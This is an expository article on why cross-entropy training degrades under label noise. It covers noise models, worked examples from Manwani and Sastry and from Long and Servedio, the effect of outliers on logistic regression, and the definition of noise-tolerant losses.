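# Why cross-entropy training fails under label noise, and the theorem on noise-tolerant losses by Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry

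## Classifiers, loss functions and wrong labels

Label noise means that some of the class labels in a classifier's training data are wrong, while the inputs, such as photographs, are unchanged. Most neural network classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the label. Wrong labels can change which network has the lowest penalty. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved that mean absolute error has the same minimiser with noisy labels as with correct ones, as long as the errors are spread evenly over the K classes and affect less than a share 1 − 1/K of the labels.

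Even the datasets that researchers trust most contain wrong labels. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has been the standard test for image classifiers since 2012. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators checked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which is used for testing, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks nearly identical to anyone but an expert. The team identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

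Even the error rate depends on who relabels the images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, set aside the images on which these annotators were unsure and found that 11.1% of labels were wrong. An older relabelling of the same images gives 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

Those are test labels. For training labels, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with three workers per image. Compared with the known correct labels, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong for 9% of images.

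Frénay and Kabán, in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list the usual causes of wrong labels: the labeller has too little information, experts make mistakes, some classes are a matter of judgement, or someone makes an error when encoding or transmitting the data. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) adds a newer cause, the output of large language models.

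### From scores to a loss

A classifier for K classes takes an input x and computes K scores, z = (z_1, …, z_K), which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into predicted probabilities u = (u_1, …, u_K):

u_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. With three classes, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give u = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) after rounding. The classifier predicts the class with the largest u_i, which here is class 1.

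These predicted probabilities may differ from the true class probabilities at x, written p = (p_1, …, p_K), which are the chances that an input like x really belongs to each class. For a sharp photograph of a cat, p is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. For a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog, the probabilities of both classes can lie between 0 and 1, and then even a perfect classifier will sometimes be wrong.

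A loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction u fits a label y. The table gives the values of four losses for u = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the true class is 1, for the correct label and for each of the two wrong labels.

| Loss | Formula | Label 1 (right) | Label 2 (wrong) | Label 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log u_y | 0.36 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | 2 − 2u_y | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
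| Squared error | ‖u‖² + 1 − 2u_y | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 0–1 loss | 0 if the top class is y, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cross-entropy uses the natural logarithm, and with two classes it is also called log loss or logistic loss. MAE is the sum of the absolute differences between u and the one-hot label vector, which has a 1 in position y and 0 everywhere else. Position y contributes 1 − u_y, and the other positions together contribute the remaining probability, which is also 1 − u_y, so the total is 2(1 − u_y). Some papers, including *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026), write MAE as 1 − u_y, which is half as large but doesn't change which prediction is best. Squared error is the sum of the squares of the same differences. In its formula, ‖u‖² means u_1² + … + u_K², which is 0.54 in the example.

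The model makes the same correct prediction in all three columns, but the loss is high whenever the label is wrong, because it is computed from the label rather than the true class. If the model were more confident and gave the class named by the wrong label a probability of only 0.001, cross-entropy would rise to 6.9. Cross-entropy grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, whereas MAE and squared error never exceed 2.

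The 0–1 loss is the one people usually care about, because its average is the error rate. But it is poorly suited to training, because a small change in the scores normally leaves it unchanged, which gives no information about which way to adjust the model. The other three losses change smoothly with the scores and are used in its place.

### Risk, and the classifier that minimises it

To judge a whole classifier f, one averages its loss over everything it might meet. The risk of f is the expected loss over the distribution of inputs and labels:

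R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

With true labels, this is the clean risk. Replacing y with the corrupted label gives the noisy risk. Under the 0–1 loss, the clean risk is the probability that f misclassifies an input.

The minimiser is the classifier with the lowest risk within a model class, the set of classifiers that the designer allows. That set may contain all linear classifiers, or every setting of the weights in one network. If the true boundary between two classes is a circle, a network can follow it, but a linear classifier's boundary must be straight, and which straight line has the lowest risk depends on the loss.

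Nobody can compute the risk itself, because nobody has the whole distribution. Training works on the empirical risk, the average loss over the N examples in the sample:

(1/N) × (L(f(x_1), y_1) + … + L(f(x_N), y_N))

This average approaches the risk as N grows if the classifier is fixed in advance, but it can be far from the risk if the classifier was chosen to fit the sample. A large network can push its empirical risk on noisy labels close to zero by fitting the wrong labels one by one, which researchers call memorisation, and still do badly on new inputs. The main theorem of Ghosh and colleagues concerns the risk, and describes what happens when data is unlimited and training finds the best classifier in the model class.

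### Random label errors

The simplest model of random errors comes from Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with being the first to examine such errors in learning theory. In their two-class model, an input is drawn from the usual distribution, and a biased coin toss determines whether the learner gets the correct label, with probability 1 − η, or the opposite one, with probability η. Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, or an innocent traveller is blamed for contraband that somebody else hid in the luggage.

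Angluin and Laird required the noise rate η to be below 1/2. At 1/2 the labels carry no information, and above it the opposite of the correct rule fits them better than the correct rule does. Below 1/2, noise narrows the differences between rules' disagreement rates but preserves their order. A rule whose true error rate is d disagrees with a fraction η + d(1 − 2η) of the noisy labels. At η = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them and a rule that errs on 10% of inputs disagrees with 26%. Given enough examples, a learner can therefore pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, though they also showed that finding this rule can be computationally intractable.

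With K classes there is more than one way to be wrong, and a table of label-flip probabilities describes them. Its rows are the true classes, its columns the recorded labels, and each row adds up to 1. Many papers call it the transition matrix. Symmetric noise, also called uniform noise, is the case in which every label is wrong with the same probability η and each of the K − 1 wrong classes is equally likely. For K = 3:

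| True class | Recorded as 1 | Recorded as 2 | Recorded as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − η | η/2 | η/2 |
| 2 | η/2 | 1 − η | η/2 |
| 3 | η/2 | η/2 | 1 − η |

For an input of class 1, the earlier prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a cross-entropy of 0.36 on the clean label. With η = 0.3, its expected cross-entropy on noisy labels is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.15 × 1.61 + 0.15 × 2.30 = 0.84. When η reaches 2/3, all nine entries of the table equal 1/3, and the noisy label no longer depends on the true class. With K classes this happens at η = 1 − 1/K, which for two classes is Angluin and Laird's limit of 1/2.

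### Two meanings of "noise rate"

Published noise rates need some care, because researchers who add symmetric noise to a clean dataset do it in two ways. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses the definition above, in which a corrupted label always moves to a wrong class. In *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) a corrupted label is a fresh draw from all K classes, so the correct one can come up again. If r is the fraction of labels redrawn, one redraw in K lands back on the true class, and the actual error rate is

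η = r(K − 1)/K

as Lemire Paquin and colleagues also derive. Redrawing half the labels makes 45% of them wrong with ten classes and only 25% with two.

At high noise rates, learning may be possible if the rate counts redrawn labels but impossible if it counts wrong ones. *DivideMix* (2020) reports 76.0% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a "noise ratio" of 90%. This is a redraw fraction, so 81% of the labels are wrong. The true class keeps 19% of the labels and each of the nine wrong classes gets 9%, so the true label is still the most common. If 90% of the labels had actually been wrong, all ten labels would have been equally likely and no method could have learned anything from them. Some papers mix the two conventions. *PropMix* (2021), for example, includes the true label among the options in its verbal description but leaves it out of the formula. The condition η < 1 − 1/K refers to labels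 that are actually wrong, and is equivalent to r < 1 in terms of redraws.

### Errors that depend on the class or the image

Under class-conditional noise, which many papers call asymmetric, the chance of each error depends on the true class and on nothing else about the input. An invented example for three classes of vehicle:

| True class | Recorded as truck | Recorded as automobile | Recorded as ship |
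|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Automobile | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ship | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

If the three classes are equally common, 13% of all labels are wrong, but the rate is 25% among trucks and 4% among ships. Real labelling errors can be uneven in this way too. In their CIFAR-10 labels, Wei and colleagues found that workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, and that they favoured "automobile".

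Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of each error varies with the individual input, so every x has its own table. A truck seen from the side in good light may almost never get a wrong label, while a distant one in fog gets one half the time. In 2014, Frénay and Kabán considered it still unclear which kind of noise was the most realistic. Wei and colleagues compared flip probabilities in their human labels across images with different features, and concluded that the errors depend on the individual image. Both the symmetric and the class-conditional model are therefore simplifications, at least for CIFAR-10.

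### Deliberate errors and outliers

All these models treat errors as chance events, but an attacker may flip labels on purpose and choose where each error does the most damage. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) counts such attacks among the sources of unreliable labels. Angluin and Laird contrast their own model with an earlier one by Leslie Valiant, in which an adversary controls a share of the examples and picks both the input and the label. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that, for a wide range of learning problems, no algorithm can then guarantee an error rate at or below the adversary's share. Guaranteeing at most 5% error on these problems therefore requires that the adversary control less than 5% of the examples, whereas random flips may affect 40% of them and only raise the number of examples needed.

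An outlier is an example unlike the rest of the data, whether or not its label is correct. A truck painted to look like a whale is an outlier even when it is correctly labelled as a truck, and a mislabelled photograph can be otherwise ordinary. People confuse outliers with mislabelled examples partly because both can produce unusually large losses, and Frénay and Kabán point out that many methods for removing mislabelled examples resemble outlier detection. Some inputs have no correct label. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of ImageNet's validation images contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes, so a table of label-flip probabilities has no row for them.

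## How wrong labels and outliers move the minimiser of cross-entropy

Wrong labels can change both the probabilities and the classes that the minimiser of cross-entropy predicts. If the model class contains every possible function, symmetric noise changes only the probabilities, and a short formula gives the new ones. If the model class is limited, for example to linear classifiers, the noise can also change the predicted classes, causing mistakes that training on clean labels would have avoided. A few badly placed outliers can have the same effect.

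### Lower probabilities for the same class

Take a single input x with true class probabilities p. Under symmetric noise there are two ways for its recorded label to be i. The true class may be i and the label may survive, which has probability (1 − η)p_i. Or the true class may be a different one and the error may land on i, which has probability (1 − p_i)η/(K − 1). Adding the two gives the probability of recording class i:

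q_i = (1 − η)p_i + (1 − p_i)η/(K − 1) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))p_i + η/(K − 1)

The expected cross-entropy of a prediction u at this input is −(q_1 log u_1 + … + q_K log u_K). To find the best u, subtract the value at u = q. The difference is

−(q_1 log(u_1/q_1) + … + q_K log(u_K/q_K))

The logarithm of a number t is never more than t − 1, so each term q_i log(u_i/q_i) is at most u_i − q_i. These bounds add up to zero, because u and q both sum to 1. No prediction can therefore beat u = q, and since log t equals t − 1 only at t = 1, no other prediction can match it. If the model can choose its prediction at every input separately, cross-entropy's noisy minimiser is

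u = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))p + η/(K − 1)

With clean labels η is 0 and the formula reduces to u = p.

The formula above can be derived more briefly from the redraw fraction r. In the mixture that Lemire Paquin and colleagues use, the recorded label has distribution (1 − r)p + r/K, which blends the true probabilities p with a uniform distribution. Substituting r = ηK/(K − 1) gives the formula.

Suppose there are ten classes, 40% of labels are wrong, and an input certainly belongs to one class. The minimiser gives that class a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.044. With three classes, 30% of labels wrong and p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), it gives (0.535, 0.26, 0.205). In both cases the probabilities move closer together but keep their order, because the formula multiplies every p_i by the same number and then adds the same constant. That number is positive when η is below 1 − 1/K. When η equals 1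 − 1/K, every class gets 1/K, and above that the order reverses.

Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, proved a more general version for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. In their noise model, each class j has its own probability e_j of being the wrong label, whatever the true class. Setting every e_j to η/(K − 1) gives the formula here. They conclude that cross-entropy is robust to symmetric noise and that several earlier papers were wrong to deny it. They also state the result for any network architecture, which their proof does not support because it takes the optimum over all functions. A model that cannot output q at every input may do worse, as the examples below show.

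If η is known, subtracting η/(K − 1) from each predicted probability and dividing the result by 1 − ηK/(K − 1) undoes the change. This correction matters when people use the probabilities themselves. For example, a hospital might accept a classifier's answer only when its probability is above 0.9 and send the other cases to a doctor. With ten classes and 40% noise, the minimiser never gives any class a probability above 0.6, so every case would go to the doctor, even though the classifier still ranks the classes correctly.

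Trained models show a similar loss of confidence. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied Laya, a model that takes a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples with different amounts of symmetric noise and tested it on 1,065 examples with unaltered labels. They also trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that minimises cross-entropy, on the same labels, using counts of words and character sequences as inputs.

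| Wrong training labels | Laya: accuracy | Laya: mean confidence minus accuracy | Logistic regression: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 85.9% |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 82.8% |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 79.1% |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 66.4% |

With 10% noise, Laya's accuracy hardly changed, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident. Its mean confidence fell from 93.5% to 82.1%, and to about 71% and 54% at the two higher noise rates. The formula, applied to the clean model's 93.5%, predicts 84–85%, 75–76% and 56–59%, depending on the number of options, so the measured values are close but somewhat lower. The match is only suggestive, because Khan and Misri ran each noise level once and Laya's trainer uses a calibration-aware loss instead of plain cross-entropy. The trainer also rescales the model's confidence on a slice of the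 training data that contains the same share of wrong labels. Khan and Misri note that no run separates the effect of this rescaling from that of the loss.

The formula assumes unlimited data, so it does not predict the fall in accuracy at 20% and 40% noise. Noise makes limited data less informative. In the ten-class example, the gap in probability between the true class and each of the others shrinks from 1 to 0.556, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect. The logistic regression lost much more accuracy than Laya on identical labels, 19.5 points against 8.7 at the highest noise rate. Part of the difference may come from the limits of a linear model, but the experiment cannot show how much.

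### Three points and one threshold

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, computed the noisy risk of a limited model exactly, which removes sampling error. Their example has three equally likely inputs on a line. The inputs 5 and 10 belong to class −1, and 11 belongs to class +1. The classifier is sign(x + b), which predicts +1 for every x above the threshold −b, and training can adjust only b. Any threshold between 10 and 11 classifies all three points correctly.

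They used log loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, which here is ln(1 + exp(−y(x + b))). The predicted probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−(x + b))). With clean labels the minimiser is b = −10.51, which puts the threshold at 10.51. When each label flips with probability 0.3, the minimiser moves to b = −9.86. The threshold is now below 10, so the classifier gets the point x = 10 wrong, and its accuracy on clean labels drops from 100% to 67%.

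The reason is that, at the minimum, the three predicted probabilities of +1 must add up to the expected number of +1 labels. If b increases slightly, the loss on an example changes in proportion to p − 1 if its label is +1 and to p if its label is −1, where p is the predicted probability of +1, and at the minimum these changes must cancel. The expected number of +1 labels is 1 with clean labels and 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3 with 30% flips.

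| Input | True class | Predicted probability of +1, clean minimiser | Predicted probability of +1, noisy minimiser | Chance that the noisy label is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.3 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.376 | 0.535 | 0.3 |
| 11 | +1 | 0.620 | 0.758 | 0.7 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

An unrestricted model would output the last column and classify every point correctly. This model cannot, because its scores at 5 and 10 must differ by 5. If it gave the point 10 a probability of 0.3, the point 5 would get only 0.003 instead of 0.3. The probabilities must still sum to 1.3, so the other two points make up the shortfall. Most of the increase goes to the point 10, whose probability rises above one half.

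The example depends on the model's slope being fixed. If training could also adjust the slope, using sign(wx + b), the noisy minimiser would have a flatter curve and predict about 0.27, 0.49 and 0.54. It would classify all three points correctly, though the middle one only narrowly.

Manwani and Sastry tried two other common losses on the same points. Under the exponential loss exp(−y(x + b)), which penalises confident errors far more heavily, the same noise moves b from −10.50 to −8.31, more than three times as far as under log loss. Under the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, the noisy minimiser misclassifies the point 10 even when the slope is free. Its scores at the three points are −1, 0.67 and 1.

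They also tested real measurements from the iris flower dataset. One of the three species is linearly separable from the other two, so a linear classifier can in principle be perfect. They flipped labels at random, trained on the noisy set and scored each classifier against the original labels. Logistic regression was 98.7% accurate without noise, 92.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 90.1% with 30% flipped. The support vector machine fell from 98.7% to 83.7%. These figures are averages over ten noisy versions of a small dataset, so they reflect limited data as well as the shift in the minimiser.

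### Four points that defeat every convex potential

Three years before Manwani and Sastry's paper, research on boosting had produced a stronger result. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple ones. The best-known version, AdaBoost, minimises the exponential loss and often does badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that this loss gives very large weights to examples that the vote misclassifies, including mislabelled ones. Researchers therefore proposed losses that penalise these errors less heavily, including the logistic loss, which LogitBoost uses.

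Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, showed that the problem is not specific to the exponential loss. Their result concerns losses that depend on the margin, which is the label, +1 or −1, times the classifier's score. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a large one means a confident prediction. They call a function φ of the margin a convex potential if it meets these conditions:

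- φ is convex, so its slope never decreases as the margin grows, and that slope changes continuously;
- φ never increases, and it is strictly falling at a margin of 0;
- φ approaches 0 as the margin grows without limit.

The logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−m)) at margin m satisfies all of these conditions, and so does the exponential loss. The hinge loss doesn't, because its slope jumps at a margin of 1.

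They proved that for every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a dataset of four examples that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which the minimiser of the noisy risk misclassifies two, which is no better than guessing.

All four examples belong to class +1. The classifier is sign(α_1x_1 + α_2x_2), and γ is a small positive number that depends on the potential and the noise rate:

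- the "large margin" example, at (1, 0);
- two identical "penalizers", at (γ, −γ);
- the "puller", at (γ, 5γ).

The weights (1, 0) classify all of them correctly, since every x_1 is positive. A classifier with positive weights classifies the penalisers correctly only if α_1 is larger than α_2.

For the logistic loss with γ = 0.05 and 10% of labels flipped, the minimiser of the noisy risk is (α_1, α_2) = (2.92, 3.54). It misclassifies both penalisers because α_2 is larger than α_1. The table compares it with two classifiers that make no errors.

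| Weights | Probability of +1: large margin | Each penaliser | Puller | Average noisy loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.92, 3.54), the minimiser | 0.949 | 0.492 | 0.737 | 0.541 | 2 of 4 |
| (3.04, 0), the best with α_2 = 0 | 0.954 | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.564 | 0 |
| (43.9, 0) | almost 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.342 | 0 |

An unrestricted model would give every example a probability of 0.9, which is the chance that its noisy label is +1. A linear model can do this for the penalisers and the puller, but they are so close to the origin that it needs a weight of about 44. The large-margin example then gets a score of about 44, and its loss is about 44 whenever its label is flipped. One flip in ten is enough to give this classifier the highest average loss of the three. Training therefore keeps the weights small, which leaves the three examples near the origin with probabilities well below 0.9.

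With such small weights, raising α_2 can lower the logistic loss on the puller by more than it raises the loss on the penalisers, because the puller's x_2 coordinate is five times as large as a penaliser's and has the opposite sign. At the minimum, the gaps between the predicted probabilities and 0.9, weighted by the examples' coordinates, must sum to zero in both x_1 and x_2, just as the three predictions had to add up to 1.3 in the earlier example. In x_2, the puller's gap of 0.163 counts five times and balances the two penalisers' gaps of 0.408 each. In x_1, the large-margin example's prediction exceeds 0.9 by only 0.049, but this gap counts 20 times as much as any other example's, so it balances all three shortfalls.

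The penalisers end up with a predicted probability of 0.492. They miss the 0.5 threshold only narrowly, but measured by accuracy the failure is total. Long and Servedio describe the data as forcing the learner to choose between many errors with a small loss and a few with a large loss.

The general proof shows that the risk has a minimum at which α_2 = (1 + γ)α_1 for some γ, which misclassifies the penalisers. At a minimum, the derivative of the risk with respect to each weight must be zero. For any γ, the weights can be scaled so that the derivative with respect to α_2 is zero. The condition for α_1 then requires two quantities that vary continuously with γ to be equal. As γ grows, one starts out positive and eventually becomes negative, while the other starts at zero and then stays positive, so they must be equal at some γ. By convexity, the resulting point is a global minimum. The argument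 uses no other details of φ, so it covers many losses at once.

In the journal version, published under the same title, Long and Servedio (2010) consider two common ways of preventing overfitting. Stopping training early doesn't help, because one can rotate the four points so that the bad minimiser lies along one axis, and the algorithm then reaches it in its first round. The other method is to cap the total size of the weights, but for any cap fixed in advance, they construct data on which the algorithm gets nearly half the examples wrong. This second construction is little evidence about the effect of noise, because the same algorithm would fail on those examples with clean labels too. They are so close to the origin that the loss is almost a straight line over the permitted range.

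Long and Servedio also ran an experiment to check that the result does not depend on four hand-placed points. They generated 100 datasets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 two-valued features, again mixing large-margin examples, pullers and penalisers, and flipped 10% of the labels. A simple majority vote of the features gets every true label right. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for wrong predictions.

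The theorem applies directly to logistic regression. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) restates it and lists logistic regression among the methods whose minimiser on noisy data can be no better than random guessing on clean data. Some later papers dropped the condition that the classifier is linear and wrote that convex losses are not robust to random label noise. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects many such statements and argues that the real cause is the linear model class. Long and Servedio had already noted that if any function is allowed, the algorithm can give all errors the same low loss by being equally unconfident everywhere. With 10% of labels flipped, it would predict 0.9 for all four examples.

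The damage depends on how far the data lie from the class boundary. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) allows each input its own flip probability, up to a maximum of η. For any decreasing convex loss, it constructs data that a linear classifier separates with a gap of γ, but on which the minimiser, with weights of limited length, gets a fraction η/(8γ) wrong, up to one half. At η = 0.1, a gap of 0.05 gives 25% errors and a gap of 0.025 gives 50%. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) shows that when an adversary chooses which labels to flip, minimising a convex loss over linear classifiers cannot guarantee an error within a constant multiple of the best possible one, even with normally distributed inputs and unlimited data.

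*On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020) reviews results on how much corruption a convex loss can tolerate when a linear classifier could separate the clean data with a gap of γ. To keep the error below ε, the corruption rate can be at most ε × γ, up to a constant factor, and the hinge loss reaches that limit. For an error of 5% and a gap of 0.05, the limit is on the order of 0.25%.

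### Outliers and the unbounded loss

In Long and Servedio's data, the harm comes from the example that is easiest to classify. This large-margin example is about 14 times as far from the origin as the penalisers. When random noise flips its label, an ordinary example becomes a mislabelled outlier with a very large loss. Outliers can also come from typing errors or faulty instruments, and a few of them can do more damage than many random flips.

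Wrong labels and outliers can move the minimiser of cross-entropy partly because the loss has no upper limit. If the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.000001, the loss is 13.8, about as much as the combined loss of 20 examples on which a two-class model is guessing. The loss on a badly wrong prediction grows roughly in step with the gap between the highest score and the score of the labelled class, and a gap of 100 gives a loss of about 100.

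Training follows the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each score changes. Cross-entropy can be written as −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). Differentiating with respect to z_i gives u_i, minus 1 if i is the labelled class. The gradient in the scores is therefore

u − (one-hot label)

For u = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a label of 3, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), so a training step raises the third score and lowers the other two. When the model gives the labelled class almost no probability, the entry for that class is close to −1, its largest possible magnitude. An example that the model could fit only by giving up many others therefore keeps almost its maximum effect on the scores. For MAE, the entry for a labelled class with probability 0.000001 is only about −0.000002.

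In a linear classifier, the size of an example's input also scales its effect on the weights. Each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the gradient with respect to the weights is the gradient with respect to the scores times the input. A mislabelled example at a distance of 100 from the origin therefore produces a weight gradient 100 times as large as one at a distance of 1 with the same score gradient. Statisticians call an example with extreme input values a leverage point, and a bad leverage point if its label also contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data.

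*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) analyses how bad leverage points affect logistic regression, where the maximum likelihood estimator is the classifier that minimises cross-entropy on the sample. In ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number, a single outlier can make the estimated slopes arbitrarily large, and earlier statisticians had claimed the same for logistic regression. Croux and colleagues proved that adding outliers to a dataset in which the two classes overlap can't do this, but can shrink the slopes to zero.

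Adding two outliers per input variable is enough to force the minimiser's slopes close to zero. The two examples for each variable are at the same point, far out along that variable's axis, with one labelled 0 and the other 1. A classifier with all slopes and the intercept at zero predicts 1/2 everywhere, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69, per example. If a classifier's slopes are not close to zero and its boundary is far from at least one added pair, it makes a confident prediction there, and one example of that pair has a loss larger than the zero classifier's total over the whole dataset. If its boundary passes close to every pair, it is far from the original data, and one of the original examples has a loss that large. The zero classifier is better in both cases, so the minimiser must have slopes close to zero. Placing the pairs farther out forces the slopes even closer to zero.

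With two input variables, four outliers are enough to make the fitted model ignore its inputs and predict nearly the same probability for every example, however large the dataset. Among 1,000 genuine examples, four outliers make up 0.4% of the total. Croux and colleagues add that this failure is hard to notice. Huge slopes come with huge standard errors, which alert the user to a problem, but slopes that shrink to zero do not.

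In practice, a single outlier may be enough to move the minimiser a long way. Croux and colleagues used a dataset of 39 observations that relates the volume and rate of a breath to the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin. The fitted slopes are 5.2 and 4.6. They added one observation labelled 1 and moved it along a diagonal line through the input space. It had hardly any effect when it was far out on the side where the model already predicts 1, but far out on the other side it drove both slopes towards zero and reduced the share of correct classifications to near 50%.

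To simulate moderate contamination, they drew 1,000 samples of 100 observations with two true slopes of 0.141, and added 11 mislabelled observations to each, scattered about three times as widely as the rest. The average fitted slopes fell to about 0.02, and the share of original observations classified correctly dropped from 63.8% to 59.4%. Giving zero weight to observations with extreme inputs before minimising cross-entropy kept that share at 63.5%. This also discards correctly labelled observations with extreme inputs, but these barely affect the fit.

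Wrong labels can bias the slopes even when no input is extreme. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, simulated samples of 50 and 100 observations and found that flipping 1% of the labels could bias logistic regression, as could one extreme input value. The effect depended on the true slopes, and for one set of slopes, 5% of wrong labels caused almost no bias in samples of 100. Contamination also tended to make the estimated standard errors too small, so the biased slopes looked more precise than they were. The most resistant of the alternative estimators gave less weight to observations with surprising labels or extreme inputs, and withstood at least 3% contamination of either kind.

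*Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) compares two new robust estimators with maximum likelihood and several older robust methods on simulated logistic regressions with 100 observations and five inputs. The new estimators did better than maximum likelihood even on samples without outliers, where the older methods were much less accurate. The new estimators also had smaller errors than the older methods when the outliers were extreme.

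These results are all about linear models, in which one set of weights determines every prediction, so an outlier in one place can change the predictions everywhere. An unrestricted model could fit the outlier without changing its predictions elsewhere. A large neural network is closer to an unrestricted model, but with a finite sample the same flexibility lets it memorise wrong labels.

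## The definition of noise tolerance and the first losses to meet it, 2011 to 2015

A loss is noise-tolerant if minimising it on noisy labels gives a classifier as accurate on clean data as minimising it on clean labels would. A tolerant loss can still give an inaccurate classifier, even when every training label is correct. Manwani and Sastry introduced the definition in the paper with the three-point example. They proved that the 0–1 loss is tolerant of symmetric noise, and that squared error is too if the classifier is linear. By 2015, researchers had found a simple condition that guarantees tolerance, along with several smooth losses and one convex loss that meet it.

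### The definition

With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, a classifier predicts the sign of a score f(x). Let f* be the minimiser of the clean risk under some loss, and f*_η the minimiser of the noisy risk under the same loss. Minimising that loss is noise-tolerant if

P[sign(f*(x)) = y] = P[sign(f*_η(x)) = y]

Here y is the true label, so both sides measure accuracy on clean data.

The two minimisers satisfy this equation if they are the same function, but they don't have to be. It is enough for their scores to have the same signs, or even for the two classifiers to misclassify different inputs equally often. The predicted probabilities don't need to match either. In the earlier ten-class example, 40% noise lowered the minimiser's highest probability from 1 to 0.6 but left the predicted class unchanged, which counts as tolerance.

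Some later papers add conditions. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) cites Manwani and Sastry, but requires the minimiser of the noisy risk to minimise the clean risk as well. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still compares accuracies, but assumes that each risk has only one minimiser. Without that assumption, two minimisers of the same risk could differ in accuracy, and the equation would not specify which one to use.

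Long and Servedio (2021) point out in *The perils of being unhinged* that sometimes there is no minimiser. If a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly, doubling its weights always lowers its logistic loss, so no set of weights is best. Limiting the length of the weight vector avoids this.

Tolerance also depends on the model class. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson therefore define it for a loss and a model class together, and require it to hold for every data distribution and every noise rate below 1/2. They prove that all the common losses, including the logistic and hinge losses, are tolerant if the model class contains every function. Those two losses are not tolerant when the model class contains only linear classifiers.

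The definition applies only to exact minimisers of the risk, so it does not cover a classifier fitted to a limited sample or one whose training stopped before reaching the minimum.

### The 0–1 loss

Suppose that each label flips with probability η, below 1/2. Where a classifier is right about the true label, it disagrees with the recorded label with probability η. Where it is wrong, it disagrees with probability 1 − η. Under the 0–1 loss, the clean risk R(f) is the classifier's true error rate, so its noisy risk is

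R_η(f) = η(1 − R(f)) + (1 − η)R(f) = η + (1 − 2η)R(f)

Angluin and Laird's disagreement rate has the same form. Since 1 − 2η is positive, a classifier with a lower clean risk always has a lower noisy risk, so the same classifiers minimise both. The proof works for any model class, including one in which even the best classifier makes mistakes.

In the three-point example, with inputs 5, 10 and 11 and 30% of labels flipped, the correct threshold, between 10 and 11, has a noisy risk of 0.3. A threshold just below 10 gets one point in three wrong, so its noisy risk is 0.3 + 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.43. Minimizing the 0–1 loss therefore still gives the correct threshold, whereas minimizing log loss moves it to 9.86.

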